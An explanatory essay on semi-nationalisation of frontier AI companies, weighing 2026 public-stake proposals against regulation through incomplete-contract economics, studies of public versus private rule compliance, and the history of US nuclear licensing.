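# Semi-nationalisation as a way of regulating private companies, and whether regulation works without it

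## What semi-nationalisation means and what is in dispute

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a socialist, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, both proposed that the American public own part of the country's leading AI companies. Sanders wanted half of each large company's stock. Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models. Cappelletti and Kim reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders in a private meeting that he also favoured public equity, though not as much as 50 per cent.

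All three were describing semi-nationalisation, in which the state takes part of the ownership of a company, or some of an owner's powers over it, while the company stays partly or wholly in private hands. None of them was asking for nationalisation, in which the state takes full ownership of a company or industry.

People often conflate two questions about semi-nationalisation: whether a government can regulate the makers of a powerful technology without it, and whether it is new or already common in industries such as defence and electricity. Answering one does not settle the other, since an arrangement can be long established and still be unnecessary.

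### From ordinary law to full ownership

A government can regulate a company in several ways without owning shares in it. One of the lighter ways is to require the company to report to it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president prioritise government orders and support industries needed for defence. Licensing goes further, because it forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Governments can also control prices, as the Civil Aeronautics Board once did for American airlines. A government that is a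 large customer can press for the contract terms it wants. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Other arrangements work through shares. A golden share, often worth little money, lets the state veto listed decisions. The Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. An equity stake is an ordinary shareholding, with or without votes and a board seat. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, for $8.9 billion, as Hajdari notes in *Public ownership of AI?*. The government also took a majority stake in General Motors during the 2009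 rescue. Takeover is the most extreme arrangement. Between 1944 and 1946 the French state nationalised gas, electricity and coal, replacing roughly 200 generating companies and 1,150 distributors in electricity alone.

### Shares without control, control without shares

The steps in this sequence are not in order of state power. The American government holds about a tenth of Intel, but it agreed to be a passive holder, with no seat on the board. Such a stake brings in money if the company prospers but gives the state little say in what the company does. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, owns US Steel, but the American government's veto was enough to keep a plant open. In 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, though it held no shares in the company.

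"Semi-nationalised" may therefore mean shares without control or control without shares, and public argument often fails to distinguish the two. R Street Institute, for example, counts a dozen companies in which the administration has obtained "direct equity stakes, or 'golden shares'", and puts Intel and US Steel in the same list. Many economists regard the core of ownership as residual control, which is the right to decide whatever no law or contract has settled in advance. A passive shareholder has given up most of that right, while the holder of a golden share has kept part of it and very little else.

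A state could own part of a company and still hardly regulate its conduct. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies but said of taking stakes in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also repeated his opposition to regulating AI. In June, the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one (Fortune, 2026).

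### The main positions

Bernie Sanders thinks the public needs an owner's powers over AI companies. In his Senate office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he objects that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" is deciding the future of AI "with no democratic input", and argues that Americans must be able to slow the technology down. His bill would give the stock to a seven-member commission, which would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Also on the left, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes for a different benefit, their "civic dividends", in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants full nationalisation and likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction.

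Sanders does not show that a statute could not achieve the same result. A Congress willing to take half the stock of the largest AI companies would presumably be willing to pass a licensing law, and a regulator with licensing powers can stop a dangerous release without owning any stock. The best reply is probably that legislators have to say in advance what they forbid, while an owner can decide as events unfold. This argument from residual control is strongest where the technology changes faster than the law.

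Opponents hold that regulation is enough and that state ownership corrupts it. The R Street Institute would deal with AI's harms through broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. It argues that once the state holds stakes, officials start choosing which firms deserve support, firms put their effort into pleasing politicians, and the government gains influence over what AI models may output. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government that owns part of the companies has reasons to make sure they never fail. This is plausible given the sums involved. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial interest in the company's growth.

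Yet R Street's best historical evidence concerns regulation without ownership. R Street quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Kahn later found it so entrenched at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which owned no airlines, that he helped to abolish the agency. If he was right, capture comes from responsibility for a single industry, and a licensing agency for AI would be exposed to it too. R Street largely accepts this, since it lists licensing among its fears.

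A third group doubts that there is still a clear line between private and state control. An article in The Cairo Review places formal seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum. Control begins with visibility through reporting and model evaluations, then moves to conditional permission, where government is a party to decisions about risky releases, and then to operational integration, with classified work and priority access to chips and power. The article argues that the contest is "no longer ownership but authority", and that American AI companies will come to look like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Similarly, China's government can steer AI companies through procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power without seizing them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a related argument in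 1969, when he said that the big American defence firms were really public firms already.

### Cheng and Katzke on soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, worked out this third position in detail in 2024. They were answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted that the US government would gather frontier AI work into a single project like the wartime Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke expected something more gradual, which they called soft nationalisation: a state's control over private companies grows step by step through contracts, orders and rules, with or without shares. (R Street uses "soft" more narrowly, for equity stakes and profit-sharing.)

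They argue that private American firms lead the field and will probably be among the first to build AI with transformative effects, including military ones such as autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. They also note that American governments have for decades treated technological superiority as a national priority, and conclude that Washington will increase its control over these firms as the models become more capable. They present this as a forecast, not a recommendation.

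They list thirteen sets of levers, most of which run from mild to severe.

| Area | Milder levers | More severe levers |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Board seats; government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Licences; a ban above a set threshold |
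| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | Licences or bans for particular uses |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government allocation of key researchers |
| Research | Classification; export controls | Government ownership of intellectual property |
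| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory practices and outside audits |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal power to switch a system off |
| Shareholding | A minority stake or golden share | A majority stake; a full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | A windfall tax; capped returns for investors |

Most of these tools have been used before, though nobody has applied so many of them to one young industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the government took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

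They argue that control grows in steps, because each new fear calls for a different combination of levers, and officials will choose one that is strong enough for the problem and legally and politically feasible. They illustrate this with three invented scenarios. In the mildest, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers in 2027, and Washington restricts where such people may work and travel. In the next, evidence of Chinese drone swarms in 2029 leads to security clearances, government board members and permits for advanced chips. In the last, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design targeted viruses in 2035. The government buys only that company outright and deals with related research through bans and licences.

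They think a total takeover of the industry is a last resort, for three reasons. Policymakers would fear losing the competition and variety of approaches behind the American lead. The practical and legal obstacles are also enormous, because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024 and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. And the government could probably meet its security needs with less control.

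The price of a buyout has gone up. Sanders's office values half the stock of the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, which implies about $14 trillion for all of it. But Sanders would collect the stock as a one-time tax and pay nothing for it, so price is a weaker barrier than Cheng and Katzke supposed, though the legal and political fight would be no smaller.

Their early readers raised two useful objections. The first was that the label covers too much, since it includes government contracts and routine monitoring, and most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalised. These readers also thought it might put off people who would accept monitoring under a plainer name. The authors largely conceded this, agreeing that "soft nationalisation" was a poor name for many of the individual levers. They said they had been trying to fit a whole spectrum under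 one heading.

The second objection, from one reader, was that the forecast treated AI as a normal technology. The reader thought that a government seriously alarmed about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would find a way past the legal and economic obstacles, and that the result would be full nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. The reply was that Washington wants only certain kinds of control over frontier AI, chiefly over security uses, and could have them while leaving ownership and most commercial uses alone. The reply also argued that even if full takeover came in the end, officials might need three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and would try weaker measures in the meantime. This second argument is stronger because it predicts the order of events without claiming to know the outcome.

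Events since then fit the forecast reasonably well on control. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day period for the government to examine new models before release, and The Cairo Review describes soft nationalisation as already under way. The share proposals fit less well, because Cheng and Katzke expected national security to drive each step, whereas Trump presented public stakes as a way for Americans to profit from AI's success.

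### Four questions for every case

Since a count of shares reveals so little about control, four questions help in comparing cases as far apart as nuclear power and AI.

1. Who owned the company?
2. Who made the decisions that mattered? For an AI company these include whether to train a model, when to release it and who may use it.
3. What could the state do that an outside regulator could not? If a regulator with ordinary legal powers could have done the same, the state's stake or special rights added nothing to regulation.
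4. What went wrong? The answer has to cover the harm that the state failed to prevent as well as the harm that came from its own involvement, and the question applies equally to regulators that never owned a share.

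## What a government gains and loses by owning a firm instead of regulating it

Under ideal conditions, a government that owns a firm can achieve nothing that it could not achieve by writing rules for a private one. The case for ownership therefore depends on how far real conditions fall short of the ideal, and above all on how much a law or contract has to leave unspecified.

### When ownership makes no difference

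*Privatization, Information and Incentives* (1987), by the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz, sets out the conditions under which a government cannot improve on private production by producing something itself. Their result, which they called the fundamental privatisation theorem, relies on an auction. The government decides what each possible level of output is worth to society, promises to pay the producer that amount, and sells the right to produce to the highest bidder. The winner keeps the difference between this payment and its costs, so the most profitable output is also the best for society. If that output is worth $100 million and costs $70 million to produce, competing firms will bid nearly $30 million for the right, and the government will receive almost all the profit.

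The theorem holds only if at least two bidders compete, are indifferent to risk and share the same beliefs about costs. The government must also know what the output is worth, measure what it receives and keep its promise to pay. These conditions rarely all hold. Cautious firms bid less than the right to produce is worth. A firm that knows it can produce more cheaply than its rivals can win at a low price and keep the difference. A firm that fears the government will cut the payment once the plant is built may never build it.

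Sappington and Stiglitz concluded that the choice between public and private production mainly affects how easily the government can intervene later. A government that owns a firm can step in more easily when circumstances change. If ministers interfere for bad reasons, private ownership helps by making intervention harder.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines contracts that cannot fully describe the quality the government wants, with prisons as its main example. In its model, ownership matters only when the contract is incomplete, because the owner has residual control, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

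The government and a manager agree on a basic service at a fixed price. The manager can then put effort into two kinds of change that the contract does not mention. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, as when a prison hires cheaper guards. Effort *i* goes into improving quality, and is worth *β(i)* to society after subtracting the cost of making the improvement. Each unit of either effort costs the manager one unit of money. Both sides can see the results but could not prove them to a court, so they cannot write the results into the contract.

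The best outcome for society is the one that maximises

c(e) − b(e) − e + β(i) − i.

More effort is worthwhile until one extra unit brings exactly one unit of benefit. At the social optimum, c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where c′ is the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ are defined in the same way.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's permission. The owner keeps the whole saving while the public bears the harm, so the owner keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1. The government will pay extra for a quality improvement only if the two sides strike a new bargain. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so the owner invests in improvements only until ½β′(i) = 1. The private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

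A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and still carry out some of the manager's ideas, losing only a share λ of the gains. The manager can bargain for half of that share, so the conditions become (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. The harm b now counts in the manager's decision, because the government will not approve a saving that does more damage than it is worth. But the manager has little incentive to attempt either kind of change, because the manager receives only λ/2 of the gains.

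This example uses invented numbers to show how the balance of gains and losses can change. Let c = 8√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5, and suppose first that cost-cutting does heavy harm, with b = 6√e.

- Society would choose e = 1 and i = 4. The net gain is (8 − 6 − 1) from cost-cutting and (8 − 4) from quality, or 5 in all.
- The private owner chooses e = 16 and i = 1. Cost-cutting saves 32, does 24 of harm and takes 16 of effort, which is a loss of 8. Quality adds 3, for a total of −5.
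- The public manager chooses e = 1/16 and i = 1/4. Cost-cutting adds about 0.44 and quality 1.75, for a total of about 2.19.

If the harm is light, with b = √e, the ranking reverses.

| Harm from cost-cutting | Arrangement | Effort on cost, e | Effort on quality, i | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (6√e) | Social optimum | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Heavy (6√e) | Private ownership | 16 | 1 | −5 |
| Heavy (6√e) | Public ownership | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.19 |
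| Light (√e) | Social optimum | 12.25 | 4 | 16.25 |
| Light (√e) | Private ownership | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Light (√e) | Public ownership | 0.77 | 0.25 | 7.11 |

The net benefit is measured against the basic service, so −5 means the public would have been better off if the owner had changed nothing. The private owner puts in the same 16 units of cost-cutting effort whether the harm is heavy or light. The public manager does little in either case, which avoids harm when most of the available savings are damaging but misses worthwhile savings when they are not. With these numbers, private ownership gives the larger net benefit once the harm falls below about 3.84√e.

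### How much of the harm a rule can reach

Regulation also fits into this model. Hart and colleagues do not analyse it separately, but they note that any regulatory policy amounts to an incomplete contract, and vice versa. An enforceable rule reduces b, the part of the harm that the owner is free to ignore.

In the heavy-harm example, if a regulator could measure all of the harm and charge a private owner for it, the owner would choose e = 1, the socially optimal choice. The net benefit would be 4, compared with 2.19 under public ownership, because a private owner still works harder on quality than a public manager does. Charging for only about 55 per cent of the harm would be enough to make private ownership as good as public ownership. The case for public ownership therefore depends on harms that nobody can specify in advance or prove afterwards, and it weakens as regulators learn to measure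 them.

Written standards for prisons can be much more precise on some matters than on others. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of them mandatory. They covered food in detail, down to calories and the time between meals, but were vague about force, which guards could use as a last resort for justifiable self-defence, to protect others or property, and to prevent escapes. They also contained little about the quality of the guards.

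Hart and colleagues found some evidence that quality suffered in these loosely specified areas. Tennessee compared one private prison with two state prisons over fifteen months, though three prisons are too few to settle the matter. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the state prisons reported 21 and 51. It also reported 30 uses of force, while they reported 4 and 6. The state's evaluators still rated all three prisons highly and thought differences in reporting might explain the gap.

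Another problem is that, in the model, a rule does not reduce b if nobody enforces it. A company called ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the Immigration and Naturalization Service, having won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed, but gave them less training than the contract required. The immigration service did little to enforce the training clause. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

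Hart and colleagues would leave weapons production to private firms, because a government can test whether a weapon meets its specification and because innovation matters a great deal. They would not privatise the armed forces. A government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but if it had hired a private company to hold its nuclear weapons, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

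This is a good argument for being able to act on suspicion, but a licensing agency can also do that if it has the power to suspend an activity before anyone has proved a violation. Such an agency has taken over some of the owner's residual control. Hart and colleagues similarly observe that the right to run a prison may matter more than who owns the building.

The model gives much less support for passive stakes, because private managers still decide how far to cut costs and the state only collects part of the savings. A golden share gives the state more control, but only over specified decisions, so the state cannot use it to prevent harms from decisions that nobody thought to include.

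### What the model assumes about governments

In their basic model, Hart and colleagues assume that the official in charge wants what is best for society. They then relax this assumption in two ways. A corrupt politician can collect a larger bribe by selling a prison than by appointing its warden, and so will privatise too much. A politician who depends on public-sector unions may keep too much in public hands, to reward supporters with jobs and higher wages. Reformers therefore need to know which problem is worse in their own country.

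The model also assumes that public managers are easier to replace than private ones, and much of the case for private firms depends on this. If λ were 1 in the worked example, so that nothing could go ahead without the manager, public ownership would yield 3.75 when the harm is heavy and about 12.2 when it is light. Private ownership would still be better when the harm is light, but by much less. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes the weak incentives of public managers to their lack of control rights and their expectation that the government will cover their losses. This explanation seems more convincing for large companies, because governments may find it hard to replace the managers of a complex firm but find it even harder to let a firm they own go bankrupt.

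### A government enforcing the law against itself

When the state owns a firm, it has to enforce the law against itself, however good its intentions. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", because public agencies have allies in legislatures and courts who can win them exemptions. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost an environmental case over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

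Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested on a large scale whether public bodies break rules more often than private firms. They expected this because complying is politically harder for public bodies. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges. Penalties are also weaker against public bodies. A fine falls on the public that the regulator is meant to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot credibly threaten to close the Navy.

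"When Governments Regulate Governments" compared public and private facilities that do similar work under the same American laws. Its Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, between 2010 and 2013. Governments owned about 89 per cent of these. The statistical models controlled for past violations, local incomes and unemployment, differences between states and years, and facility characteristics such as size.

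| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
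| Financial penalty for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on lenient enforcement, where only one of the three differences is statistically significant. The clean air differences are also small in absolute terms, at about one percentage point each. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, not just power plants and hospitals, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the variety of facilities in the larger group.

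The study also does not test whether a treasury that receives dividends from a company will press its regulators to go easy on it. Most of the public facilities were local, and the regulators were state and federal agencies that earned nothing from them. The results support the view that governments find it politically awkward to punish one another. They also suggest that separating the owner from the regulator is only a partial remedy, since here the two already belonged to different levels of government. Congress tried separation within the federal government when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

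In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatisation could be a solution but was not the only one. Governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Later evidence on drinking water

Davies and Probst had also reported earlier, in *Regulating Government*, that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, and that they made up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of it. Fu, Liu and Swallow's *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, a larger study of drinking water, used more than two million violation records from 1988 to 2017. It too found that public systems broke health-related rules more often, but that they committed fewer monitoring violations, by roughly one a year for every ten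 systems. Konisky and Teodoro had found the opposite on monitoring.

Fu and colleagues suggest that some private systems deliberately skip tests because a missed test costs less than a failed one. They also found private systems that never submitted the missing samples. If they are right, private systems have a better health record partly because they skip tests. Fu and colleagues decline to conclude that public water is less safe. Hart and colleagues predict the same behaviour from a private owner, who saves money where the regulator cannot see the harm.

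The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Konisky and Teodoro left out small systems, while Fu and colleagues included even restaurants and petrol stations with their own supply. Among large systems in the same state, Fu and colleagues' estimates imply that public ones commit about 0.14 more monitoring violations a year than private ones, close to Konisky and Teodoro's 0.18. The gap almost disappears when Fu and colleagues compare systems within the same municipality, so local conditions may explain a good part of what looks like an effect of ownership.

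Both studies also depend on an EPA database of information supplied by states. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the EPA did not define types of ownership for the states and did not verify or correct what they entered.

### Why a small stake may be worse than none

These American studies compare public with private facilities and don't cover semi-nationalised ones. In *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied partial state ownership in China. They traced the state's share of each company's capital, including indirect holdings through other firms, and matched it to security tests on 6,211 popular mobile apps. The tests looked for the same 120 kinds of loophole throughout.

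China's Cybersecurity Law took nearly its final form in June 2016, with specific fines for companies that failed in their duties. Lin and colleagues compared apps before and after that date, grouping them by who owned the developer. Companies with substantial state ownership improved the security of their apps by about 5 to 7 per cent more than purely private companies, while those with a minority state stake improved it by about 2 to 3 per cent less.

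Lin and colleagues explain this by two effects that grow at different speeds. Regulators become more lenient as the state's stake rises, because officials have an interest in the company's success and the company hears about inspections in advance. The state gains control more suddenly, when it becomes the dominant shareholder and can appoint the managers. A company with a small state stake can therefore benefit from lenient regulation without the state supervising how it is run. They cite state-owned coal mines in China that shut down before inspectors arrived, and Brazil's state-controlled oil company Petrobras, which regulators treated leniently while the government wanted to keep fuel prices low.

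This is the most relevant evidence on partial ownership, and it counts against the idea that a small stake is a cautious first step towards control. But only 289 of the apps came from companies in which the state held at least half of the capital, and the effects appeared only where the risk of punishment and the cost of compliance were moderate. Because a percentage of capital leaves out special rights, the results also don't show how a small stake with a veto would perform. The paper argues that the same conflict can arise in democracies, since it comes from the state being both shareholder and regulator, but offers no test of this outside China.

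### Capture without ownership

A regulator can lose its independence even when the state owns no part of the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation, because it can protect them from competitors. A few companies with much at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who each lose a little. A regulator that depends on the industry for information, or whose staff hope to work there later, may come to see problems as the companies do. Alfred Kahn's experience with the Civil Aeronautics Board fits this account.

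Capture can undo the main argument for regulating private firms. The worked example favoured private ownership once a regulator could control enough of the harm, but a captured regulator may never write the necessary rule, or may not enforce it. Hart and colleagues report that ESMOR lobbied politicians and made political contributions to win contracts. Regulation can also go wrong without capture, as when price controls reward utilities for building more than their customers need.

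A partial stake seems unlikely to cure capture. The company can still lobby, and it can now tell ministers that a strict rule will reduce the value of the public's shares. Ownership with real control could help, since the state could appoint managers who do not resist the rules, as Lin and colleagues found in companies with substantial state ownership. Whether this works would then depend on the politicians who appoint those managers.

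Bortolotti and Perotti, in *From Government to Regulatory Governance*, favour private operation in many cases. They argue that citizens may find it harder to restrain politicians who abuse a state company than governments find it to regulate a private one. In countries with weak institutions, a newly privatised industry can capture its regulator, so they argue that the state should hand over control only as fast as it builds a strong enough regulator.

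## Nuclear power in the United States: from state monopoly to licensed private firms

The American nuclear industry comes closest to a direct test of whether a government can control a dangerous technology without owning it. In 1946 the federal government owned all of the country's bomb material and every plant that could produce it in quantity. By the mid-1970s private companies owned most of the power reactors, and the fuel inside them, under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The test is imperfect because the purpose also changed, from making bombs to generating electricity.

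### Why Congress gave up ownership

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, which can release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. The commission also owned every plant that produced this material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb. It could run the plants itself or hire private companies to do so, but these contractors had to report to it, accept frequent inspections and follow its safety and security rules. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, and the army had already used it in the wartime Manhattan Project.

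In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the NRC's official history, Walker and Wellock (2010) trace the monopoly to the early cold war, when Congress put weapons and secrecy first. Congress reversed itself in 1954, also because of the cold war. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would develop it first, and one commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race". Officials also wanted to show that the science behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good.

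The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel. Companies in the Atomic Energy Commission's demonstration programme paid for their own plants and borrowed the fuel, with no charge for its use for seven years. Because the state owned the fuel that every reactor needed, the industry was close to semi-nationalised for the decade after the Act.

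Few companies rushed to build reactors. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed that the government build six pilot plants, and Congress narrowly rejected the bill. Insurance was another obstacle. Private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor, which seemed too little for a serious accident, and General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government helped. The Price–Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of government cover and limited owners' liability. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure of $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". In a finding that is still in the U.S. Code, Congress gave the law's aims as protecting the public and encouraging the industry. Walker and Wellock judge that encouraging the industry was the main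 motive.

The cap may weaken the owner's incentive to be safe, because victims or taxpayers bear the cost of any damage above the limit. The required cover had grown to about $660 million by 1987, when Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* examined the Act's effect on safety incentives.

In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress to end mandatory government ownership of nuclear fuel, and the industry agreed. Continued ownership might have tied up $3 billion to $4 billion of public money by 1980, according to the commission's *The Atomic Energy Program—1964*. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Power companies could own their fuel from August 1964 and had to own it after June 1973. The commission kept its enrichment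 plants and processed private uranium for a fee.

Congress (1964) also specified that allowing private ownership of nuclear material took away none of the commission's authority to regulate it. Companies still needed a licence to possess the material, so the government gave up little control when it gave up ownership. The main safety disputes of the next decade were about cooling systems, radiation limits and waste, not who owned the uranium.

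### One agency to promote and to regulate

The 1954 Act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for making weapons, encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from that industry. The conflict between these duties became public within two years.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that can produce more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission refused to show their report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the commission only if the committee kept it secret. While the commission was still reviewing the application, its chairman,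 Lewis Strauss, revealed that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

In August the commission granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission "would not ordinarily issue a construction permit" before satisfying itself on safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor's fuel melted.

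The commission behaved similarly in 1971, when its experiments cast doubt on the emergency systems that cool a reactor after a leak. Utilities were pressing it to license plants faster, and it tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee.

The commission owned no shares in the utilities, so it cannot have acted this way to earn dividends. It had a duty to make the industry grow, and its officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than to assume that companies would build the reactors. A government shareholder could face the same conflict, but the airlines' regulator faced it too.

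Congress split the commission in 1974, giving promotion to the Energy Research and Development Administration and licensing and safety to the NRC. Critics had long objected that the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but safety was only part of the reason for the change. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon had asked Congress for an agency that could license reactors more quickly.

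Some statistical evidence suggests that the split helped. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that when the review for an operating licence took 1 per cent longer, the reactor later had about 0.4 per cent fewer reportable safety events a month, and it treats this as a sign that separation made plants safer. The link is indirect, because environmental law and public opposition also lengthened reviews, and a long review may partly reflect when or how carefully a company built its plant.

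### What a licence allows the state to do

Under the 1954 Act, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to load fuel and run it. Engineers knew too little in the 1950s to write general standards, so the commission judged each design separately. In 1956 the chairman of its safety advisers said that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

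A licence gives the state powers beyond approving or refusing the initial application. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets out several that resemble an owner's.

| Power of the NRC | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Change the terms of a licence | After a change in the law or in the NRC's own rules |
| Revoke a licence | After a false statement, a breach of the rules, or the discovery of facts that would have justified a refusal |
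| Take back nuclear fuel | After revocation, or sooner if defence or public safety urgently requires it |
| Enter a plant and run it | In cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety, with compensation |
| Keep a plant running after revocation | When the public needs it, with compensation |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds some of an owner's residual control. It can revoke a licence because of new facts, even if the company has broken no rule.

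Some of these powers were still law in 1989. The NRC (1989) stated that it had never run a plant or ordered one to run, and that Congress had provided no money for compensation. A federal regulation, *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*, lets the NRC suspend licences and order plants to operate if Congress declares a war or national emergency.

In practice, the NRC relies on inspections and shutdowns. After 1979 it expanded its resident inspector programme to place at least two inspectors at every plant site. In March 1987 it ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut the Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. State governments can sometimes stop a plant too. New York refused to help plan for an emergency at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the utility eventually agreed, in return for concessions, not to operate the plant.

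Unlike an owner, the NRC does not appoint a utility's managers, and in ordinary times it cannot make a company build a reactor or generate electricity. When utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, the NRC had no power to make them start again. A government that wants more of a technology therefore has a stronger reason to own part of the industry than one that only wants the technology to be safe.

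### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the reactor's core melted, and some 144,000 people left the area. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

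Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. Public ownership would not by itself have solved this problem. The NRC needed people to study reports from working reactors, and it set up an office for this after the accident.

The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees considers it surprisingly successful. He calls the companies hostages because, after the accident, a disaster at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation". It probably helped that most utilities had local monopolies, so they seldom lost customers by teaching another company to run its reactor better.

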